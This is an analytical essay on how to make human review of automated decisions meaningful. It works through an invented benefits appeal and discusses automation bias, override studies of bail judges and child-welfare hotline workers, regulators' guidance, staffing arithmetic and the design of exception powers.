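Suppose the claimant telephones on 13 March to appeal, and a reviewer opens the case the next morning. She reads the interviewer's original entry, the agency's letters and the note of the claimant's call before she reads the system's summary. Starting with this primary evidence protects against errors made when a person or program turns evidence into a label. Here, the interviewer's office recorded the fact that the claimant "did not attend", and the system changed this to "not cooperating", which is a guess about the claimant's motives. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives a simpler example. A misplaced comma can make an amount look large enough to suggest fraud, but a person who sees the original figure will quickly recognise a typing error.

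The reviewer then telephones the claimant, because the file may not contain the fact that matters. "What happened in the first half of March?" is a better question than "Why did you refuse to cooperate?", which assumes that she refused. The claimant explains that she was in hospital and sends a photograph of her discharge letter. The Dutch authority cautions that people may find a request for more information unpleasant, so the reviewer should ask only for what could change the decision, which in this case is the dates of the hospital stay but not the diagnosis.

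Before she opens the system's classification or score, the reviewer writes down her provisional view that the claimant had a good reason for missing the interview and should get her benefit back. This protects the reviewer from anchoring, the tendency to cling to the first figure or label one sees. The Dutch authority warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" will influence a reviewer's judgement. Some hospitals encourage radiologists to make an initial judgement before seeing the software's recommendation, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor.

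An appeals reviewer can't be completely blind to the outcome, since claimants don't appeal when their payments continue. But the agency can hide the score and the system's reasons until she has recorded her view. It could also mix in some files that the software decided in the claimant's favour, so that she can't assume every file ends in a refusal. Similarly, when an algorithm selects people for investigation, the Dutch authority suggests adding randomly chosen people whom it did not select.

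She waits until now to compare her view with the system's output. The comparison helps protect against her own mistakes, because the software may have detected something she missed, such as a date of birth that doesn't match the one on the discharge letter. If her view differs from the output, she should look for the fact that explains the difference, which here is that the software had no hospital dates. If she and the software had used the same facts and only weighed them differently, she would have less reason to trust her own judgement.

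The reviewer needs the power to restart the payment herself. Otherwise she can only make a recommendation to a manager who has not spoken to the claimant. She also needs to know how to use that power. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a manager receives an alert from monitoring software that an employee is underperforming. He sees at once that the alert is linked to the wrong employee, but nobody has told him how to change the system.

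Next she writes her reasons, which should mention the evidence. It is hard to explain why a discharge letter was or wasn't enough without having read it, so this requirement discourages her from agreeing with the software out of habit. The agency should require reasons whether or not she agrees, because if only overrides need explaining, agreeing takes less work. Written reasons are still weak proof of a real review, since a language model can draft them in seconds.

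Finally, she records her provisional view, the final decision and the evidence she used. The agency can then check whether reviewers abandon most of their provisional views after seeing the score, a problem it could not detect from the final decisions alone. Without records, it may be unable to show that any review took place. In a reply to the Dutch regulator, the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) lists the regulator's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow an automated selection, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate that it did.

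Colorado's definition of meaningful review covers some of these steps but leaves their order open.

### Automation bias

Most of this procedure is meant to counter automation bias. Psychologists distinguished two kinds of error in early research on this bias, much of which concerned aviation. A pilot makes an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no warning, and a commission error by following the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. A benefits reviewer who upholds the stop despite having a discharge letter in front of her makes a commission error.

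In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the same operator to check the machine. More recent experiments have found automation bias among experts too. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

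People can also be wrong to distrust a program that is more accurate than they are, often after seeing it make an error. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. A reviewer who has just found one bad decision may therefore be too suspicious of the ones that follow.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared what governments expect of human overseers with research on how people oversee algorithms. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised the discretion of judges or officials, and seven required human input to be "meaningful", though none of these seven defined the term precisely. To Green, the research suggested that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. They are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations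 can make them trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

Green's second criticism is that the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt bad software. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court accepted that the program had faults but allowed judges to consider its scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if judges may use a score only when they would have imposed the same sentence anyway, there is no reason to use it.

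Green's pessimism is most convincing when the reviewer has the same information as the software, because she is then trying to outperform a program that the agency bought for its accuracy. Her task is easier if she has just received information the software lacked, such as a discharge letter. Green also accepts that better procedures may help, and cites evidence that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the result.

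Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, published in 2024. People who could adjust an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. Letting people intervene made them more willing to use the algorithm but made the resulting decisions less accurate. This kind of safeguard is therefore of little use to the people affected by the algorithm's worst errors.

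Lee and colleagues then tested experts at work during the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective US university. Two models each scored 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10. The models were trained on slightly different sets of past applications and were about equally accurate overall, but their scores differed for 73% of applicants. The admissions officers saw only one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random. If the officers deferred to the software, they should have admitted applicants more often when they saw the higher of the two scores.

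Among the 14,305 applicants who had received two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points. If the scores had no influence, a gap of at least that size would appear by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21). The effect also did not grow consistently as the difference between the two scores increased.

The result is encouraging, but the effect could be larger than it looks. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an increase of 0.42 percentage points means roughly a tenth more admissions. The margin of error extends to about one point, which would mean a quarter more. The experiment therefore rules out that officers mechanically follow the score, but the score may still influence them modestly.

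It also doesn't show that the officers were good at catching errors, because neither score was known to be wrong. They may have weighed the score sensibly or ignored it. Admission rates rose with the displayed score, but they would have done so even if no officer had looked at it, because the models give strong applicants higher scores and officers admit them more often.

The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters. An appeals reviewer who opens a file headed "not cooperating, benefit stopped" is under much more pressure to agree with the decision. Lee and colleagues did not vary how the score was presented, so they can't say how much the presentation mattered.

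Other evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a child welfare hotline whose staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. In London, according to Green, police officers judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Experts sometimes resist automation bias and sometimes don't, so an organisation has to measure how its own reviewers behave.

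### Time limits, penalties and blame

An organisation can make automation bias much worse by giving reviewers too little time. In a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

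Targets can have the same effect as a short deadline. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income benefit claimants had reported, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because managers set targets for the number of notices and cared less about their accuracy.

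Reviewers also have to feel safe disagreeing with the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. The system logged every change, and according to the Dutch authority, a trainer who had helped design the tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

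A reviewer who wants to protect herself will agree with an automated system even when she thinks it is wrong. Suppose she is 90% sure that the system has wrongly stopped a benefit. If she overrides it, there is a one in ten chance that she is mistaken and will have to explain herself to a manager. If she agrees with it, the claimant will very probably lose money she is owed, but nobody will question the reviewer.

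A lawsuit in Minnesota accuses UnitedHealth of imposing this kind of pressure. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued over nH Predict, a program from the company's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth relied on the estimates to cut off care that patients' doctors considered necessary. They also allege that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. A target that tight would leave an employee almost no freedom to act on what she learned about a patient.

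UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The ruling decided which claims the law allows, not whether the allegations were true. The estates also allege that the program is wrong 90% of the time, but they base this on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, which is not an error rate. The inspector general, a public auditor, found a 97% reversal rate for naviHealth, but that figure does not show why employees made the original decisions.

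Reviewers may put their employer first even without threats. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness.

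When something goes wrong, the reviewer is also the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the system and the people who chose it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said the technology had not failed, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the two officers could have investigated more carefully. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the department's other leaders were responsible for the decision to use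 it.

A reviewer who never opens the claimant's letter should answer for it, so reviewers should not have complete immunity. The Dutch authority wants organisations to check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes. One workable approach is to hold reviewers responsible for following the procedure, and managers responsible for the time, tools and software they provide.

### Apparent and actual control

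A signature on a decision letter indicates that a person was involved, but not whether that person controlled the result. In *Strange Loops* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser ask whether the appearance of human control matters, apart from whether a human is actually in control. Green borrows their term "skeuomorphic humanity" for a process that gives a false impression of human judgement. A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, such as moulded stitching on a plastic dashboard.

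A claimant who wrongly believes that an official has already weighed her illness may see no point in appealing. Conversely, if a letter attributes an official's decision to "the system", the claimant may use her appeal to attack the software and never ask for the official's notes.

An organisation can mislead itself in the same way. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the UK regulator's report on its discussions with employers, concludes that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". According to DLA Piper (2026), most of the employers thought their tools only supported human decisions.

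The ICO also found that human involvement was sometimes uneven, and told employers to apply it to every candidate at the same stage of hiring. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 applications. Nobody has considered the other 450 applicants, who are the ones with a reason to complain, even though the recruiter may sincerely say that she chooses whom to interview.

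These findings are weaker evidence than an audit, because the employers volunteered and the ICO says it carried out no investigation. Volunteers may take more care than other employers, in which case the problem is more common than the report suggests, but they may also use more automation than most.

### Two regulators' standards

The Dutch authority and the EDPS have both published guidance on what actual control requires. The Dutch draft appeared in March 2025 and the final version in July. The EDPS published its guidance that September and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) the following May. Both want reviewers to have enough time, training and information, and the authority to overrule the software without fear. Neither sets a minimum time, and the Dutch authority says the right amount depends on the decision.

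The Dutch guidance is more detailed about what reviewers see. A red risk score, for example, implies guilt before the reviewer has read anything. If the screen lists people alphabetically by town, someone in Amsterdam may be more likely to be investigated than someone in Zoetermeer. The EDPS pays more attention to checks on the reviewers, such as outside audits and a second person who examines important decisions. The second person can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case separately. The EDPS considers checking the first decision well suited to important administrative decisions when there is time.

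Both also recommend explaining the software's output to the reviewer, but this advice is less well supported. The EDPS itself cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple explanation. A reviewer probably benefits more from knowing what the software did not consider, such as hospital records, than from a persuasive explanation of what it did consider.

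The Dutch authority and the EDPS differ more on what makes a review meaningful. The Dutch authority is assessing whether a decision still counts as solely automated under the GDPR, so it looks mainly at the process, such as whether the reviewer can consider facts the algorithm ignored and influence the outcome. The EDPS, which says it is not interpreting the law, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. A conscientious reviewer whose overrides did as much harm as good could therefore pass the Dutch authority's test but would fail the EDPS's.

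The Dutch approach is more useful to a claimant because she can apply it to a single case. If the log shows that the reviewer closed her file after ten seconds, she has a strong argument that no real review took place. She can't show whether the agency's reviewers improve decisions in general, since only the agency has the figures. But an agency that answers the Dutch questions well may still have reviewers who correct almost nothing, and it won't find out unless it tests them.

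### Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes

The simplest measure of reviewers' independence is how often they agree with the software, but it is easy to misread. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean the system is very good or that officers rarely question it. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point about processes with almost no overrides.

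The table shows four offices that each review 1,000 decisions and override 20, so all four agree with the software 98% of the time.

| Wrong decisions by the software | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| 200 | 0 | 20 | 220 |

Override rates can't distinguish these offices, even though the first makes no mistakes and the last only does harm. They are still a reasonable place to start looking, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists them among the measures that the final Dutch guidance recommends.

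To measure how often reviewers catch errors, the agency has to know the right answers in advance. It can create fictional cases that contain known errors and add them to the reviewers' ordinary work. If it adds 200 such cases and the reviewers catch the errors in 60, the detection rate is 30%, though chance could move that figure by about six percentage points in either direction.

Airports use software called Threat Image Projection, which occasionally inserts a picture of a fictional weapon or other threat into a luggage scan and then tells the screener whether they spotted it. The Dutch authority recommends a version of this test, which it calls "mystery shopping", for automated decisions.

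The planted errors should resemble the ones that harm real claimants. Suppose 100 of the 200 are visible in the file, such as an income of £24,000 entered as £240,000, and reviewers can find the other 100 only by telephoning. For the test to be fair, someone has to answer the calls to the fictional claimants. If reviewers catch 55 of the visible errors and five of the others, the overall rate is still 30%, but the agency has learned that its reviewers hardly ever telephone anyone.

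False alarms matter as much as missed errors. A reviewer who overturned every decision would catch all 200 planted errors, so the agency should also plant 200 correct decisions. If reviewers overturn 20 of those, the false alarm rate is 10%. With a 30% detection rate, review would then do harm in an office where one decision in ten is wrong, because out of 1,000 decisions reviewers would correct 30 and wrongly overturn 90.

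A low detection rate may be a sign of automation bias, or the reviewers may be rushed or badly trained. To find out, the agency can show the planted cases to half of the reviewers with the software's output and to the other half without it. If the first group catches 30% of the errors and the second 50%, the output is making reviewers worse. If both catch 30%, hiding the output will not help, and the agency should look at time and training first.

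How an agency runs the test can distort the result. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, so reviewers who receive all 400 planted cases in one week will probably do better than usual. Spreading the cases over a month or more avoids this. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the software. Telling them that tests take place and that nobody will lose their job over one result should reduce that risk.

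### How many reviewers an office needs

None of this is possible without enough staff. Suppose an agency receives 900 appeals a day, a proper review takes 20 minutes on average, and each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews. The agency then needs

(900 × 20) / (6 × 60) = 50 reviewers

at work every day. If each of them is away one working day in six because of holidays, illness or training, it has to employ 60.

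The 20 minutes should be an average, not a limit. The day's work might be 700 simple appeals at ten minutes each and 200 difficult ones at 55 minutes each. If managers stopped every review at 20 minutes, they would save time only on the difficult appeals, which are the most likely to need a phone call or a second document.

Extra safeguards require more staff in proportion to the reviews they add. A second reviewer for one appeal in ten means 90 more reviews a day and five more people. Planting 400 test cases over a month of 20 working days adds 20 reviews a day, or about one more person. That is a small addition for the only reliable evidence of whether the other 50 reviewers are catching mistakes. The test cases are too few to judge individuals, because each reviewer would see only about four of the 200 errors, and someone who misses three may have been unlucky.

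If the agency has only 30 reviewers at work, they have 12 minutes for each appeal. That may be long enough to read the claimant's letter and check it against the file. But a reviewer who has to phone the claimant, wait for a photograph of the discharge letter and write proper reasons will fall behind, and will soon learn to skip the call if her manager counts closed cases.

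## Whether overrides and exceptions improve decisions

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and full authority can be wrong to overrule the software. It is hard to check whether overrides help, because an organisation usually doesn't see what the other decision would have led to.

### The outcome nobody sees

When a judge overrides a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, court records can't show whether she was right, because someone in jail can't miss a court date. If she jails 20 defendants the program recommended releasing, the records look the same whether all of them would have fled or all would have come back to court.

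Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Released defendants with similar records may be a poor guide to what these 20 would have done, because the judge may have jailed them for something the records leave out, such as a threat to a witness. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes a further difficulty, which is that people often have aims that are not built into the program. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence because the crime was grave may have predicted the risk correctly.

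Good studies need an accident or experiment that shows what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. Courts sometimes assign cases to judges more or less at random, software sometimes breaks down, and occasionally an organisation agrees to an experiment.

### Bail judges against the program

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A program scored the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The law allowed them to consider only the same risks as the program, so differing aims should explain little of the disagreement.

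Random assignment gave the judges similar mixes of defendants, so the researchers could use lenient judges' results to estimate how the program would have performed. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, and their results come close to showing what would have happened if the program had decided. The researchers extended the trend across all the judges to estimate the remaining outcomes. They then compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone didn't count against a judge. Without random assignment, they could have concluded only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the program.

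With it, they put the figure at 90%. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

The researchers add that releasing everybody would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, below the 15.9% among the defendants the judges released. The judges did a little better than this comparison suggests, because they released only 83% of defendants. About 13.2 in every 100 defendants therefore committed misconduct, and releasing everybody would have raised that to 14.7.

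The other 10% of judges, only about six people, beat the program. The estimates are too rough to identify them with confidence. But their success wasn't just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

The better judges used the program's own data much as their colleagues did, but differed in how they used facts that the program ignored. Each judge's report also gave, for example, the defendant's address and any warning from a court officer about mental illness or a threat to others. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. In a survey, the weaker judges ranked demographic facts such as race as far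 more important than the better judges did, and gave less weight to mental health, drug use and money. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

Angelova and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the data that the program had. The better judges outperformed the model, so their extra information was probably helping them. The weaker judges did worse than the model, which means they would have made better decisions by following their own habits mechanically.

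These judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore strong evidence against overrides based on a hunch from reading a file, but much weaker evidence about appeals in which the reviewer has just received new information, such as a discharge letter.

Public pressure does not seem to improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

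### When the program is the weaker party

Other studies of courts have more mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In a simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions. He estimated that at least a fifth of judges made systematic mistakes, and that letting an algorithm decide where those mistakes occurred would improve the results. Whether the algorithm should make every decision was much less clear.

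In a field experiment covering 1,891 cases, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk score, would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than judges working alone did. Judges who were shown the score's recommendation followed it about 70% of the time, but seeing it had no significant effect on their error rates.

These results can all be true because the programs differed. Overrides can improve decisions more when the software is crude or harsh, so an agency can't tell from a study of other software whether they would improve its own decisions.

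A reviewer may treat a program differently after two years of watching it succeed or fail than she did in her first week. A short trial could therefore make the power to override look better or worse than it will be in ordinary use. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they looked at dealt with such changes in behaviour over time.

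### A fault in a child-welfare score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. It marks the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate one.

The hotline study mentioned earlier in connection with automation bias, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), used a fault as an accidental experiment. For a time, the fault fed the program false zeros about some families' histories, so the workers saw wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and checked what the workers had done.

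The workers were good at spotting risk that the program had missed. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, since social workers went on to open a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

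They were less good at spotting exaggerated risk. They still investigated 57% of the cases that the program had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all the cases it marked this way.

The workers could catch errors because they had listened to the call and could easily open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct; only the program's copy of the data was wrong. They had also learned the job before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

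### Race and the same score

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that Allegheny's workers had also reduced the racial gap that the program would have produced. After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the full analysis and published the new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

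| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the program | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the program | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Program alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The program alone would have investigated more children of both races, so comparing the absolute gaps is slightly unfair to it, but its gap is also larger in relative terms. The first row shows that the workers' gap was nearly the same before they had the program, so they mostly avoided adopting the program's larger disparity rather than reducing an existing one.

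A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions improved, and the data here don't settle the question. In the original analysis, the program was more accurate than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy. An investigation can also change what happens to a child afterwards, which makes it hard to tell whether the original prediction was right.

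People don't always produce smaller racial disparities than software does. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. Without the algorithm's score, workers may have lacked good information about low-risk Black children and judged them by a stereotype.

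### What college advisers learn by asking

Advisers at Georgia State University talk to the students concerned. In a trial that began in 2016, 1,037 students there received either ordinary advice or more intensive help from specially trained advisers, who also had a program that flagged students at risk. After six years, the graduation rate was seven percentage points higher in the intensive group. The trial also ran at ten other institutions, but none saw a significant benefit.

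The trial tested the advisers and the program together, so it can't show which of them helped. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) tried to separate their effects using the records of 5,269 meetings. They tested whether an adviser's action still predicted how a student would do after accounting for everything an algorithm could have known. If it did, the adviser had probably acted on information an algorithm wouldn't have had. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed this test, which is more than chance would normally produce, and those five made up about two thirds of the advisers' actions. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and family circumstances.

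Schechtman and colleagues prove that one can't tell from records alone whether an action was both well aimed and effective. Suppose an adviser sends a student to the financial aid office because the student mentioned that his father lost his job. If the student then drops out, the adviser clearly had information that predicted it, but the referral may not have helped him. The researchers give good evidence that conversations bring out facts that databases lack, but only suggestive evidence that the advisers used those facts well.

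### Designing a power to make exceptions

All these studies concern people who disagree with a prediction. An agency can't judge an exception to a rule by whether someone is later arrested or graduates, so the design of the power to grant exceptions matters more.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its recommendation *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) is mainly about excusing businesses and individuals from regulations in advance. ACUS advises agencies to set and publish standards for granting exceptions, treat similar cases alike, explain each exception in writing and state how long it lasts. It reports no test of whether these practices work.

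In one version of the invented case, the agency excuses a hospital stay only if the claimant reports it within seven days. The law would first have to allow exceptions, since an agency can't give itself that power. The agency might then let any reviewer excuse a single missed deadline and keep larger exceptions for a senior colleague. Needing approval would make exceptions harder to grant but would not prevent them, as the Allegheny workers showed. Reviewers could grant an exception when the claimant was unable to comply and excusing her would not defeat the purpose of the rule. A closed list of excuses would be easier to apply, but it would only lengthen the rule, and reviewers still couldn't excuse anything not on the list.

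The reviewer's written decision could be short:

> The claimant reported her hospital stay on 13 March, ten days after the interview she missed. Her discharge letter shows she was on a ward throughout the seven-day period. The limit is meant to discourage invented excuses, and excusing her does not weaken it. This exception covers only the interview of 3 March.

The agency can publish this as an example, with the names removed. ACUS recommends publishing representative cases to show people what is likely to qualify. The next patient can then point to the example, and a reviewer who refuses her has to explain how her case is different. ACUS also suggests considering public comment before granting an exception. That might suit a factory's emissions permit, but it would be slow and intrusive for somebody's illness.

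Published examples may also make reviewers less afraid to intervene. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because they made leniency less risky for the judge. A precedent might protect a cautious reviewer in a similar way.

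### A limited number of exceptions

Some exceptions use up something scarce, as when a caseworker gives a homeless family a place that the rules would have given to someone else. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can depart from the rules only a fixed number of times.

In each period, two households need one place. The default gives it to the household in greater need, and an override gives it to the household that would benefit more. The caseworker should override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later, which is

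V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1).

Here τ is the number of periods left, including the current one, k is the number of overrides left, and V is the total welfare she can expect from that point on. The expression is the value to her of having one more override from the next period onwards.

Suppose a reviewer has two decisions left and one override. For each decision, there is a 50% chance that the default is already best. Otherwise, an override gains 10 units on average, so saving it for the last decision is worth 5 units on average. If every gain is between 8 and 12 units, she should use the override on the first decision whenever it would help. Now suppose that 90% of gains are only 2 units and 10% are 82. The average is still 10, but she should save the override if the first decision offers a gain of only 2. Her chance of using it on the first decision falls from 50% to 5%.

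Pokharel and colleagues prove that the overall size of the gains does not by itself affect the decision-maker's choices. If every gain were a hundred times larger, waiting would also be worth a hundred times more, so she would make the same choices. Her choices depend on the shape of the distribution of gains, especially how often the rare, enormous ones occur.

The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, when caseworkers placed homeless households without a formula. Caseworkers mainly chose between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. There was no official recommendation to override, so the researchers fitted a small decision tree to the caseworkers' choices and treated departures from the tree as discretion. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week,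 the odds that a caseworker would downgrade a household to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of any departure from the tree were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

That is consistent with people rationing their exceptions, but simpler explanations would also fit. The researchers accept that the Monday result may be due to staffing, or to households being worse off after waiting all weekend. The model also assumes that the caseworker can see how much each household would gain, and most of the bail judges could not predict nearly that well.

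An earlier study of the same city, *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), is more encouraging about the caseworkers' judgement. It estimated how much transitional housing would raise each household's chance of staying out of the homeless system. The households that caseworkers upgraded stood to gain more than a random selection would have, and those they downgraded did not lose correspondingly. These gains are a model's estimates, since nobody saw how a household would have fared in the other type of housing.

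None of this is a reason for a benefits agency to cap its exceptions. Excusing one patient's late hospital report doesn't reduce the benefits available to the next. Under a quota, someone who fell ill in December might lose her income because the reviewers had used up their exceptions by November.

### Inconsistency, favouritism and bias

The main objection to discretion is that two people with the same facts may get different results, perhaps because one knows somebody in the office or reminds the reviewer of a relative. Evidence from US courts supports this concern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Virginia, Black offenders received longer sentences than their risk scores would suggest, while employed and married offenders received shorter ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than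 for white ones.

Pokharel and colleagues conclude that caseworkers in St. Louis used their discretion consistently. Given one household that had received transitional housing and one that had not, a more complex model could tell which was which about 94% of the time. But consistent decisions can still be unfair, as they would be if a caseworker always favoured men. In the simple version of the model, the rules for transitional housing differed depending on whether a man or a woman headed the household.

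Written reasons partly guard against favouritism and bias. They let a refused claimant compare her case with one that succeeded, and they make it awkward for reviewers to grant favours they can't explain. But a biased reviewer can still write down a respectable reason, and may even believe it.

Comparing reviewers reveals some problems that aren't apparent from the reasons they give. If the agency assigns appeals at random, its reviewers should grant exceptions at roughly the same rate. If one grants 30 in 200 cases and another grants 12 in 200, chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large. The figures don't show which reviewer is right, so a third person should reread a sample of both reviewers' cases without knowing who decided them. The agency should also compare how often claimants of different races, sexes and disability statuses receive exceptions, because comparing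 reviewers won't reveal a prejudice they all share.

When an agency often grants the same exception, the best remedy is to change the rule so that the exception is no longer needed. ACUS advises agencies to consider changing a regulation once they have approved many similar exceptions to it. If 40 of the invented agency's 45 exceptions last year were for patients who were still in hospital when the seven days ran out, it should count the days from discharge. The outcome for these patients would then no longer depend on which reviewer they got. The other five cases may have nothing in common and would still need a person's judgement.

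### When to trust the override

An override is most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks. The Allegheny workers had the correct family history, and the Georgia State advisers met the students in person. But extra information is not enough. The bail judges also had facts that the program lacked, and most of them made worse decisions than it did. An out-of-state address does little to predict what a person will do next, unlike the broken leg in Meehl's example.

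A reviewer who has only the same facts as the software should usually defer to its predictions, unless the software has a known fault or has proved harsh in practice. The reviewer need not defer on value judgements, such as whether an excuse is reasonable.

An agency could ask every reviewer who overrides a prediction to record on a form which fact the software did not have. A note such as "She was in hospital, see letter" takes a few seconds to write. A reviewer who can't name such a fact may still be right, but a colleague should look at the case before the decision goes out. For an exception to a rule, the reviewer would instead have to explain the rule's purpose and why applying it in this case would not serve that purpose.

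## Independent appeal bodies and correction of the whole system

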